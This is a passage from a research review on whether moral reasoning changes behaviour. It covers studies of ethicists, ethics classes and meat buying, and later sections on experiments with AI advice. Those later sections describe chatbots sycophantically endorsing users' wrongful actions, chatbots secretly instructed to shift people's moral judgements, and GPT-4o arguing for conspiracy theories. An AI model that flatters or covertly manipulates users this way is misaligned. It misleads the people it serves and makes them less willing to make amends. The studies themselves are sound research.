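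The employee's case is ambiguous in the same way. If she has filed honest claims for ten years, she has good reason to doubt that she has done something dishonest now, but she would also like to doubt it. A chatbot would be unfair to her if it treated every defence as an excuse, but it would miss the one false claim if it took her good character for granted.

### Judging one's own arguments as someone else's

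Reasoning skill may matter less than whose argument people think they are judging. In "The Selective Laziness of Reasoning," Trouche and colleagues showed participants one of their own arguments about a logic problem as if it were someone else's, and told them that they had given a different answer themselves.

About half of the participants later said they had noticed. These are the results for the rest, 108 people in the first experiment and 86 in the second:

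| Share who rejected their own argument | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who didn't notice the switch | 56% | 58% |
| Those whose original answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| Those whose original answer was right | 41% | 43% |

Participants rejected bad arguments much more often than good ones. Wanting to stick to the answer they thought was theirs can't explain that difference, though it may be the only reason some of them rejected the argument. In the second experiment, participants also gave a quick answer before they had to justify it. Only 14% changed their answer while writing the justification, and people who were wrong were hardly more likely to change than people who were right. Writing down their reasons did little to help participants see their mistakes, but reading the same reasons presented as a stranger's did help.

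Excluding people who noticed the switch is a weakness, because they had more often solved the problem correctly. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* also suggests that some of those who missed it may not have been paying much attention. The results therefore apply best to people who were struggling or careless.

Participants in these experiments believed both that the argument was someone else's and that they disagreed with its conclusion. People are less demanding when they like a conclusion, so they may not judge their own reasons more strictly just because a chatbot states them. If a chatbot tells the employee that her unpaid evenings justify the claim, she will probably accept the argument because she already likes its conclusion.

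The experiments give more support to a different kind of help, in which the chatbot asks her to imagine her argument coming from someone she would want to disagree with. It could ask what she would think if a colleague charged her budget for a taxi ride they never took and gave the same explanation. This resembles the question that eliminated bias about capital punishment, since both make people consider the same reasoning with the conclusion reversed. Neither experiment measured whether people behaved better afterwards.

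### Political facts and one's own conduct

On political facts, better reasoners are usually more accurate, even when the truth is unwelcome, but they seem to be about as biased as everyone else. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the wider evidence on reasoning ability as mixed, with some studies linking it to less bias and others finding that people use it to defend what they already think. All the experiments with tables also measured people's numeracy without changing it. More numerate people differ from others in education and much else, so even a solid result would not have shown what happens when someone suddenly gets help with reasoning.

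People may be more biased about their own conduct than about politics. Kahan and colleagues argue that a mistaken belief about gun control does an ordinary person no harm, because her opinion won't change the law, while disagreeing with her friends may harm her a lot. But the employee's belief about her claim determines who ends up with the £38, so if she is wrong in her own favour, she gains at someone else's expense.

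Kunda's review includes evidence that this kind of bias affects how people see their own behaviour. People who had just read that brushing their teeth was bad for them remembered doing it less often than people who had read that it was good for them. People who had endorsed a law limiting free speech became less opposed to the law but still opposed it. All this research predates preregistration, and it doesn't show whether better reasoners were more or less prone to the bias.

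Reasoning skill may also work differently when people judge their own conduct. The table had a correct answer, so anyone who distrusted her first impression and did the arithmetic would find it. Someone who feels uneasy about her own expense claim and thinks harder may find that she was right to feel uneasy, or she may find an exception that covers her. Skill at argument helps her do either, and nobody checks her answer.

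Using a chatbot to reason also differs from reasoning well oneself. A numerate person who worked out the percentages had to see the correct answer, even if she had hoped for a different one. The employee can ask a chatbot for the best case for keeping the money and get it without doing any of the thinking that might have changed her mind. In the experiments discussed later, where AI talked people out of false beliefs, it argued against what they believed, whereas a user who asks for help with her defence is asking it to argue for her side.

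## Studies of ethicists, ethics students and people given moral arguments

Professional ethicists have spent years practising the kind of reasoning that a chatbot can now supply in seconds. They should behave better than other people if skill at moral argument improves conduct, and might behave worse if it mainly produces better excuses. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust looked for a difference in either direction and found almost none. But students who spent one class discussing the ethics of eating meat bought less meat afterwards.

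### How ethicists behave

Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, bring together 18 comparisons of ethicists with other academics. For some, they used records or direct observation, looking up how often professors had voted and counting replies to more than 3,000 emails they had sent that seemed to come from students. Others come from a survey of 980 professors in five US states, which 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors of other subjects completed.

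| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes per year, from state records | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Student emails answered | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Think regularly eating mammals is morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Say they gave at least 3% of their income to charity | 66% | 42% | 63% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to condemn eating meat, but the difference in how many had eaten meat the night before was much smaller and could be due to chance. Only 9% of ethicists thought that a typical professor didn't need to donate to charity, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. Yet ethicists reported giving about as much as the professors outside philosophy.

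Other philosophers reported giving the least, but they did best in the one direct test of generosity. Schwitzgebel and Rust promised half of the professors a $10 donation to charity in return for a completed survey. The offer raised the response rate among other philosophers from 59% to 67%. Among ethicists, the rate was 59% with or without the offer.

Schwitzgebel and Rust pooled 17 of their measures, which also included slamming doors at conferences, donating blood and phoning one's mother. Ethicists fell short of the relevant standard in 20.8% of 8,477 observations, and other philosophers in 21.1% of 9,568. Ethicists could plausibly be up to 1.5 percentage points better than other philosophers or 0.8 points worse. This precision is a little misleading, because the pool gives a lot of weight to things like leaving cups in conference rooms and omits most of what matters about a person's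 character. Ethicists did clearly worse on only one measure. Of the ethics books off the shelf in academic libraries, 8.5% were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries. Ethicists again had stricter views but behaved no differently overall and were no better at living up to their views, according to Bioethics Today's *Are ethicists more or less ethical*. The German-speaking ethicists were, however, more likely to be vegetarian.

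People's accounts of their own behaviour are not very reliable, and ethicists' accounts seem no better than anyone else's. In an early draft of their survey paper, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) checked some answers against records. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and had received all three test messages, only 31% had answered all three. Some professors also seem to have understated how much meat they ate. Among those who said they ate it once a week, 21% had eaten it the previous evening, but the figure would be at most 14% if their answers were accurate. The question about a single recent meal is therefore more informative than the one about a typical week.

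### Why ethicists might be no better

If ethicists do what they were going to do anyway and then adopt principles that fit, their views should match their behaviour unusually well. Schwitzgebel and Rust found this for voting. All three groups voted equally often, but the correlation between how good people thought voting was and how often they voted was 0.36 among ethicists, 0.14 among other philosophers and 0.01 among other professors. For charity the order was reversed, with correlations of 0.33, 0.46 and 0.62. Across all the topics, ethicists were about as consistent as everyone else. Rationalization also doesn't explain their views on meat very well, since someone who wanted an excuse to eat it would be unlikely to conclude that eating it was wrong.

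Moral reasoning could also make people worse by justifying things they would otherwise have resisted. Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, suggest that this may happen about as often as reasoning makes people better, so the two effects cancel out. For example, an ethicist might persuade herself to vote when she would rather stay at home, and later persuade herself that there is nothing wrong with keeping a library book. If reasoning made some ethicists much better and others much worse, ethicists' overall survey scores would have varied more than other professors' scores, but they didn't. The same person could still improve in some ways and get worse in others, because overall scores can't rule that out.

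They also suggest that people use moral reasoning to work out whether they have to do something they already know would be better. For example, someone lying on the sofa while her husband washes up might consider whether she is excused because she had a harder day or did more than her share last week. If she is good at this, she will neglect fewer real duties, but she will also excuse herself whenever helping is optional, so she may not help more often than other people do.

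Ethicists may also have differed from other professors before they studied ethics. Rust and Schwitzgebel speculate that people with weaker moral intuitions may be drawn to ethics because they need arguments to work out what others feel, and that reasoning then brings them up to average. The comparison can't rule this out, because professors weren't randomly assigned to their fields. Ethicists may instead improve only on the topics they study. At philosophy conferences, people at sessions on environmental ethics left rubbish behind less often than people at other sessions (3% compared with 12%). But only 67 people attended the environmental ethics sessions, and tidy people may be more likely to take up the subject.

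The comparison also includes only professors, who reason for a living. A chemist or historian has probably heard the main arguments about eating meat and can follow them. The results suggest that specialising in ethics makes little difference to how professors behave, but they are weaker evidence of how people respond to an argument they haven't heard before.

### A class on the ethics of eating meat

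Before 2020, very few researchers had measured how ethics teaching affects behavior. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two studies of donations to student charities. The four studies suggested no effect, but they were too limited to settle the question.

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) studied 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. Singer, who has long argued for vegetarianism, and Cokelet expected students to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

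Some students read an article by the philosopher James Rachels arguing that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering that producing it causes. The others read an article by Singer arguing that people should give money to save lives instead of spending it on luxuries. Each group discussed its article for 50 minutes and received a link to an optional video. The researchers also obtained receipts for 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students.

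About a week later, 43% of the students who had discussed meat agreed that eating factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The students who had discussed meat also bought less of it, contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction. Among their purchases of at least $4.99, a cut-off meant to exclude snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% in the other group.

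Students in the experiment were assigned to classes only partly at random, and the teachers who led the discussions about meat were all vegetarians who had volunteered for the topic. The researchers had not expected to get the receipts, so they couldn't preregister that analysis. They had preregistered a different test, in which students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant. Among students who used the voucher, only 10% in each group bought a vegetarian meal. With 373 vouchers redeemed, this test could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points.

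*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a preregistered follow-up with 730 students. All of them read and discussed Rachels's argument, and about half also watched an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The researchers compared these students' purchases with those of students who weren't taking the courses.

| Share of all food purchases that contained meat | Before | After |
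|---|---|---|
| 2020 experiment, discussed meat | 28% | 25% |
| 2020 experiment, discussed charity | 28% | 29% |
| Follow-up, discussion and film | 30% | 21% |
| Follow-up, discussion without film | 30% | 25% |
| Follow-up, students not in the courses | 31% | 30% |

Fewer students than expected paid with their campus cards, so these figures come from only 113 students in the courses and 226 outside them. The fall among students who didn't see the film was barely statistically significant, and no longer significant when the analysis left out cheaper purchases. The film may have strengthened the effect, but chance could explain the difference between students who saw it and those who didn't. The film had no detectable effect on students' opinions.

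Scientific American reported that Schwitzgebel thought social influence had mattered most in the first experiment, because vegetarian teachers and classmates could make giving up meat seem normal and achievable. His co-authors gave more credit to reason. The follow-up showed that the teachers didn't need to be vegetarians. Meat fell from 28% to 23% of purchases among students whose teachers ate it, and from 30% to 23% among those whose teachers didn't. Classmates may still have influenced one another. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall 39% did, ranging from 5% in one class to 79% in another.

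Students' opinions predicted their purchases only weakly. In the 2020 experiment, the correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and the share of later purchases that contained meat was −0.13. In the follow-up, 17% of purchases contained meat even among students who had said they would eat little or no meat for a month. Some students may have eaten less meat without changing their minds, perhaps because the class made meat less appetising or led them to act on a belief they already held.

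Andrew Jalil and colleagues found a similar effect in economics classes at Occidental College, also in California. They taught 215 students for about 55 minutes, either about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of eating less of it, or about economic inequality. Among students taught about meat, the share of lunches and dinners with meat fell from about 58% to 54%. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, it had returned to roughly its old level by the end of the year. A later analysis by Jalil's team, using more than 100,000 meals over three years, instead found a reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. Some of these students may have been motivated more by health than by ethics.

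### Why students changed when ethicists seemed not to

Schwitzgebel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that people tend to behave like those around them. A class can change a student's idea of what other students do, but an ethicist's colleagues keep eating meat whatever she concludes. The second is that professors who could be persuaded by an argument about meat may already have been persuaded as students.

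The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem to. The students' purchases changed by only three to nine points, a difference too small for the survey of professors to detect reliably. Ethicists were 8 points less likely than professors outside philosophy to have eaten meat the night before, with a confidence interval from 18.5 points less likely to 2.2 points more likely. That range includes an effect as large as the one on students. Ethicists could also have been up to 5.6 points less likely than other philosophers to have eaten it. They were more likely than either group to say they never ate mammals (27%, compared with 20% of other philosophers and 13% of other professors), but these figures come from the less trustworthy question about a typical week.

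Moral arguments may modestly affect what students and ethicists eat. The evidence is much better for students, because researchers tracked the same students' purchases before and after the class.

### Reading a single argument

A class combines an argument with a teacher, classmates and 50 minutes of discussion. Other researchers have tested what people do when given only a written argument, which is closer to reading a chatbot's reply.

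Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, used Haidt's story about a brother and sister who have sex. Participants read either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that people's disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, a reason that doesn't apply to a couple using contraception. The weak one was that the siblings' having sex puts more love in the world. When people answered straight away, which argument they had read made no difference. When they had to think for two minutes first, the strong argument persuaded them more than the weak one.

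This result suggests that time helps people tell good arguments from bad ones. It might explain why a delay does so little in the experiments on cooperation, where participants had no new argument to think about. But people were judging strangers in the story and had nothing to gain from either answer. Another experiment in the same paper found that people made more *utilitarian* judgements, which favour the greatest overall benefit, after doing puzzles that reward careful thought. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the paper's findings, at least one of which concerned the puzzles. Kara-Yakoubian's PsyPost article *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (2025) describes newer research in which thinking about their reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but no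 more sensitive to consequences.

Reasons seem to have less effect once people have made up their minds. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked participants to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then gave them reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both. Participants were more likely to switch after seeing only opposing reasons than after seeing only supporting ones, but the difference was small, and most kept their original answer whatever they read. Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice as better than those against it. Rehren (2020) asked people for moral judgements more than once and found that changes of mind in response to reasons didn't easily explain why their answers changed.

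This is compatible with the results on meat. A fall from 52% to 45% means that students gave up about one in eight of their meat purchases. Most of their choices stayed the same, and the researchers could identify only one student in the first experiment who appeared to have become a vegetarian. An argument that changes a small share of decisions can still have a worthwhile effect across thousands of them.

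### Arguments for giving money away

Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior*, tested whether an argument could persuade people to donate, and compared it with an emotional appeal, a picture of a single child in need. They adapted Singer's best-known argument, that you would ruin your clothes to save a child drowning in a shallow pond, so you should also be willing to give up a similar amount to save a child far away. They added that people care more about nearby victims because of how humans evolved, and that this is no reason to think distant victims matter less.

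The argument increased donations, and its effect did not differ significantly from the picture's. Lindauer and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that using both would work better than either alone, but they found no good evidence for this. *Want to Spark Charity?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2020) points out that the result still counts against the worry that reasoning spoils an emotional appeal. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's lesson on the identifiable victim effect had reduced giving, but it gave people a reason to distrust their sympathy, whereas Singer's argument gives them a reason to extend it to more children.

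Other rational appeals have worked less well. *Altruistic Behavior in Charitable Giving*, which compares a personal story, a Singer-style argument and plain facts, describes the evidence on whether rational appeals change moral behaviour as inconclusive. Singer's argument may have backfired at Riverside. Students who had read and discussed his article were less likely than those who had discussed meat to say that they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. The article counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury, so the students may have resented the criticism or just realised how much they would have to give up.

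### When an argument changes what people do

The arguments that changed behaviour all came from somebody else. Few students would have looked for an article against eating meat, but their course required them to read one. Ethicists mostly choose which arguments to spend time on, which may partly explain why their training has so little effect on their behaviour. Hearing arguments from someone else isn't enough, though, since participants in Stanley and colleagues' experiments also received reasons they hadn't asked for and rarely changed their answers. Those participants had just committed to a choice, whereas the students made a new decision at every meal.

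People can also act on an argument that goes against their interests. Students gave up some food they liked, and donors gave up money. This supports the improvement hypothesis and is hard to reconcile with the idea that people take from an argument only what suits them.

But people seem to comply mainly when it doesn't require much of them. A half-persuaded student can buy a meatless meal one day and a burger the next. Many more people were willing to pledge a day without meat than seem to have given it up, and people resisted the demand to give up luxuries. None of these researchers varied how much they asked of people while keeping the argument the same, so this pattern could have other causes, such as how familiar each argument was.

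On this evidence, a chatbot that told the employee why she should repay £38 would have a reasonable chance of changing what she did, especially if she hadn't yet decided. It would be less likely to succeed if the same reasoning required her to confess to years of false claims. It is harder to predict what would happen if she asked for arguments for keeping the money, because the students and donors heard a case for making a sacrifice, and nobody gave a comparable group a well-written case for acting in their own interest.

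## Experiments on how AI advice changes moral judgements and intentions

People who describe a quarrel to a chatbot often hear arguments in their own favour, unlike the students who discussed meat, who heard arguments for giving something up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models take the user's side, and how this affects people's willingness to make amends, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their paper, published in *Science* in March, is the most direct evidence yet that AI can give people excuses, but they measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

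### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models, the systems that chatbots run on, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some of the prompts were general requests for advice. Others were 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. They also used statements describing harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it.

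The *endorsement rate* is the share of replies that explicitly approved of the user's action, out of those that explicitly took a position on it.

| Prompts | Number | People's endorsement rate | Models' average endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors lost the vote | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements describing harmful acts | 6,560 | no comparison | 47% |

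The Decoder gives an example from Reddit, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The top human reply explained that parks don't provide bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o told the poster they weren't in the wrong and cited their good intentions.

The paper's best-known figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. According to Stanford (2026), where most of the team works, this covers the advice requests and the Reddit posts. The figure must be in percentage points, because the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. On the advice requests alone, the models approved more than twice as often as people did, and each of the 11 models exceeded the human rate by 38 to 55 percentage points.

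These rates exclude replies that took no position. A typical model took a position on only about 1,430 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly approved of roughly a tenth of the 6,560. That is less alarming than 47%, but a chatbot that avoids the issue doesn't give the user a reason to stop either. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that the findings also held when they counted implicit approval.

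Models newer than GPT-4o still often disagree with Reddit users. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) used 1,892 posts in which the top human comment blamed the poster. GPT-5.6 Terra also blamed the poster in 949 of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash in 975 and Claude Sonnet 5 in 869. Each model agreed with the human verdict about half the time, although some of their other replies may have taken no side.

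### Reddit as a yardstick

Maier and colleagues object that the human answers in the audit came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where being argumentative is the norm. They cite work by Movva and colleagues (2026) on the preferences people express when comparing replies. If Reddit users are harsher than most people, a model could look sycophantic just for being as polite as an ordinary acquaintance.

The 0% in the table also follows from how the researchers chose the posts. Reddit's vote had gone against every poster, so a model's verdict could differ from Reddit's only by being more lenient. A second group of people judging the same posts would probably have sided with some of the posters too.

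Shaoshuai Meng raised a broader version of this objection in a July letter to *Science*, which Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*. Meng pointed out that people also flatter one another, so popular comments and expert answers may be a poor guide to how people respond in real life. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors and assistants, sometimes all at once. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because users often expect a chatbot to be neutral. They add that their results also held with judgements from paid online workers. They consider it an open question whether friends would have been more agreeable than strangers.

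Maier and colleagues' own experiment provides a better comparison, because their AI and human advisers talked to the same kind of people about the same donation. Using a method adapted from Cheng and colleagues, they found that 87% of the AI advisers explicitly or implicitly affirmed the person's plan, compared with 47% of the human advisers. Only 3% of the human advisers, and none of the AI advisers, challenged the plan outright. Reddit's commenting norms can't explain this gap. However, splitting a lottery prize with a charity isn't wrongdoing, so the experiment doesn't test how the advisers would have responded to someone who had behaved badly.

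### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being a Reddit poster whom readers had blamed for a conflict but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the readers. In the other experiment, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. The sycophantic version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did.

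Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their own behaviour. These are the differences between people who received sycophantic replies and people who received non-sycophantic ones:

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
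| Imagined conflict, varying the tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives. People who have lived through a conflict know more about it than those who imagine one from a written description, and they have probably already made up their minds. The published figures imply that average willingness to repair in the live chats was about 4.9 with the non-sycophantic chatbot and 4.4 with the sycophantic one, so the average participant was still slightly inclined to make amends after talking to the sycophantic chatbot.

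The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had received non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies. This supports the ratings, since writing an apology takes more effort than choosing a rating. However, the analysis was exploratory, and participants wrote the letters for the researchers without sending them to the other person.

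A warm, human-like tone did not change how sycophancy affected either rating. Participants trusted replies more when the researchers told them a person had written them, but sycophantic replies influenced them just as much when they were told an AI had. Labelling advice as AI-generated would therefore probably not protect people from the effects of sycophancy. Sycophancy had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective, and many people described sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest".

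People also rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, and said they were 13% more likely to return to the same adviser with similar questions. Ratings and stated intentions are weaker evidence of demand than choices with consequences, but they suggest why a company that trains its models on users' ratings might end up with a sycophantic one.

Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the effect on repair. If so, a chatbot can make an apology less likely just by leaving out the other person, without inventing a defence for the user.

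The live chats were about fairly minor and ambiguous conflicts, because the researchers wanted opinions that could change and didn't want to distress anyone. Someone who had clearly done something terrible might be harder to reassure. The researchers also had only the participant's side, so some people who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. This is less of a problem in the imagined conflicts, where Reddit users had at least agreed on who was to blame.

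### A comparison between two chatbots

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic AI with an anti-sycophantic one, so their experiments can't show the effect of consulting an AI rather than deciding without one. The non-sycophantic replies disapproved of what the user had done.

If people who hadn't chatted with anyone would have rated their willingness to repair at 4.9, the sycophantic chatbot reduced it by half a point and the critical one had no effect. If they would have rated it at 4.4, the sycophantic chatbot had no effect and the critical one increased it by half a point, which would support the improvement hypothesis. Their rating could also have fallen between 4.4 and 4.9, in which case the sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair and the critical one made them more willing.

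Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often interpreted "neutral" replies as implicit approval. This is a good reason to distrust a neutral chatbot as a baseline, but it doesn't explain why no group rated the conflict without advice. Other researchers have tried a neutral condition. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic AI with one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, and two of the experiments also included an AI that challenged the user.

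The missing group matters more to the employee deciding whether to ask a chatbot at all than to a company choosing between two versions of one, because Cheng and colleagues compared two versions directly.

### Reasons and verdicts

A reply that takes the user's side usually contains both a verdict and reasons for it, and the experiments on quarrels don't show which of them influenced people. In an experiment on a moral dilemma with 1,269 people, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl gave some participants advice with a justification and others only the advice. Both groups followed it equally readily. This was also true when the researchers attributed the advice to a moral adviser instead of a chatbot, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to machines. The researchers suggest that advice of any kind gives people an easy way out of a dilemma.

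The same three researchers had found earlier that ChatGPT gave contradictory advice about whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Reading either answer shifted people's judgements towards it, and people underestimated how much it had influenced them.

Landes, Francis and Everett found that people defer to moral advice from AI, but not blindly. People may also be easier to sway in an artificial dilemma than in their own affairs, because in the dilemma both answers are defensible and neither affects them. The employee would lose £38 if she followed a verdict to repay the money, and she could easily dismiss a verdict given without a reason. When Paxton and colleagues gave people two minutes to think about an argument, a strong argument persuaded them more than a weak one.

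If a verdict is often enough by itself, the excuse hypothesis needs adjusting, because a user who only wants permission may accept "you did nothing wrong" without needing a respectable reason. Making a chatbot's arguments more rigorous would then do little to stop people using it to excuse themselves, because they would rely on its approval and might hardly consider its arguments.

### Chatbots instructed to change moral views

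Two studies from 2026 instructed chatbots to influence people's moral judgements. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o either *deontological* principles, which forbid certain acts whatever their consequences, or *utilitarian* ones. Participants discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of these chatbots, judging each one after discussing it.

In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would bring about a greater good, so the two philosophies conflict. In the other ten, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, so both philosophies reject it. If a person rejects a share *R*₁ of the harmful acts in the dilemmas with conflict, and *R*₂ in those without, the usual formulas for her utilitarian inclination *U* and her deontological inclination *D* are

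*U* = *R*₂ − *R*₁ and *D* = *R*₁ ÷ (1 − *U*).

A few changed answers can change the scores considerably. Someone who rejects five of the ten harmful acts on which the philosophies conflict and nine of the ten on which they agree has *U* = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and *D* = 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. If a chatbot then persuades her to reject three more of the acts that serve a greater good, *U* falls to 0.1 and *D* rises to about 0.89.

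In the first experiment, 124 people judged the dilemmas alone, discussed them with a chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. Their judgements moved towards the chatbot's philosophy and were still closer to it at the end. But the experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot, and 34 of the 160 people recruited dropped out. The second experiment was better, with 274 people and a comparison group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The deontological chatbot raised deontological inclination by 0.77 standard deviations relative to that group, and the utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian inclination by 0.67.

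These effects are large, but participants were judging the same dilemmas they had just discussed. Lyu and colleagues consider the two-week interval long enough to show that participants had internalised the arguments. Participants might instead have remembered their previous decisions on the same 20 dilemmas.

The second experiment did ask about 11 policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia. Lyu and colleagues report that the deontological chatbot made people less willing to vote for all 11. They base this on *indirect effects*, which combine the chatbot's effect on people's inclinations with the association between those inclinations and opinions on each policy. They randomly assigned the chatbots but not the inclinations, so people with strong deontological inclinations may oppose the policies for other reasons, such as being more religious.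 The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy.

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied only 53 people, mostly in their early twenties, recruited at the University of Hong Kong. On a nine-point scale, participants rated how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their minds, and another four with one that avoided moral questions. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person's rating was above five and for strictness if it was below.

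| Average rating of immorality | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot avoided moral questions (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Choosing the direction from the first rating creates a problem called *regression to the mean*. People's ratings vary a little from one occasion to the next, so an unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by a less extreme one, even without advice. The chatbot argued for leniency where ratings were already likely to fall, and for strictness where they were likely to rise. This effect doesn't show up in the average for the comparison acts, because the falls and rises cancel out. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled it out, but assigning the direction at random would have avoided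 the problem.

The claim that the effects grew stronger over two weeks is also doubtful, since the later ratings did not differ significantly from those made straight after the chat. Opinions about how severely to punish the wrongdoers changed little and inconsistently. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them, but people can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person.

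The second experiment by Lyu and colleagues deserves more weight than the Hong Kong study because it was about five times as large and had a separate comparison group. Together, the two studies make it likely that a chatbot can shift people's moral judgements in whichever direction its instructions specify, at least about cases it has just discussed with them. Neither study measured whether anyone behaved differently.

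### Arguing against beliefs and arguing for them

The most hopeful evidence about AI arguments comes from research on factual beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. An AI model then discussed that evidence with them over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted for at least two months. This result supports one assumption of the improvement hypothesis, that people won't simply discard unwelcome arguments from an AI.

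Some of the same researchers later instructed GPT-4o to argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. GPT-4o was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it. Telling it to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote the theories. That safeguard works because there is little true evidence for conspiracy theories. It would help less with the taxi claim, where a chatbot can build an excuse entirely from facts.

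In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes on four divisive political issues more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effect. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the results more cautiously, noting that standard models had no effect and that models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree shifted attitudes only sometimes. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots to the disagreeable ones, as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) also notes. Rathje and colleagues attributed the more extreme attitudes to one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment to validation. A chatbot that stopped flattering its users but still selected facts in their favour might therefore be less pleasant but just as misleading.

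Rafael Batista and Tom Griffiths (2026) explain how selected facts can mislead even someone who reasons well. They adapted a task that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. In Wason's version, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a secret rule, and they try to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guess that the numbers must go up by two, and test this with sets like 8, 10, 12. These sets fit both their guess and the real rule, which is that the numbers must increase. To find their mistake, people have to try a set that breaks their own rule, such as 1, 2, 7.

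In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, participants tried to discover a rule with help from an AI. An ordinary model made them less likely to discover it and more confident in their wrong answers, about as much as a model instructed to be sycophantic did. About five times as many participants discovered the rule when they instead saw examples drawn at random from everything that fitted it.

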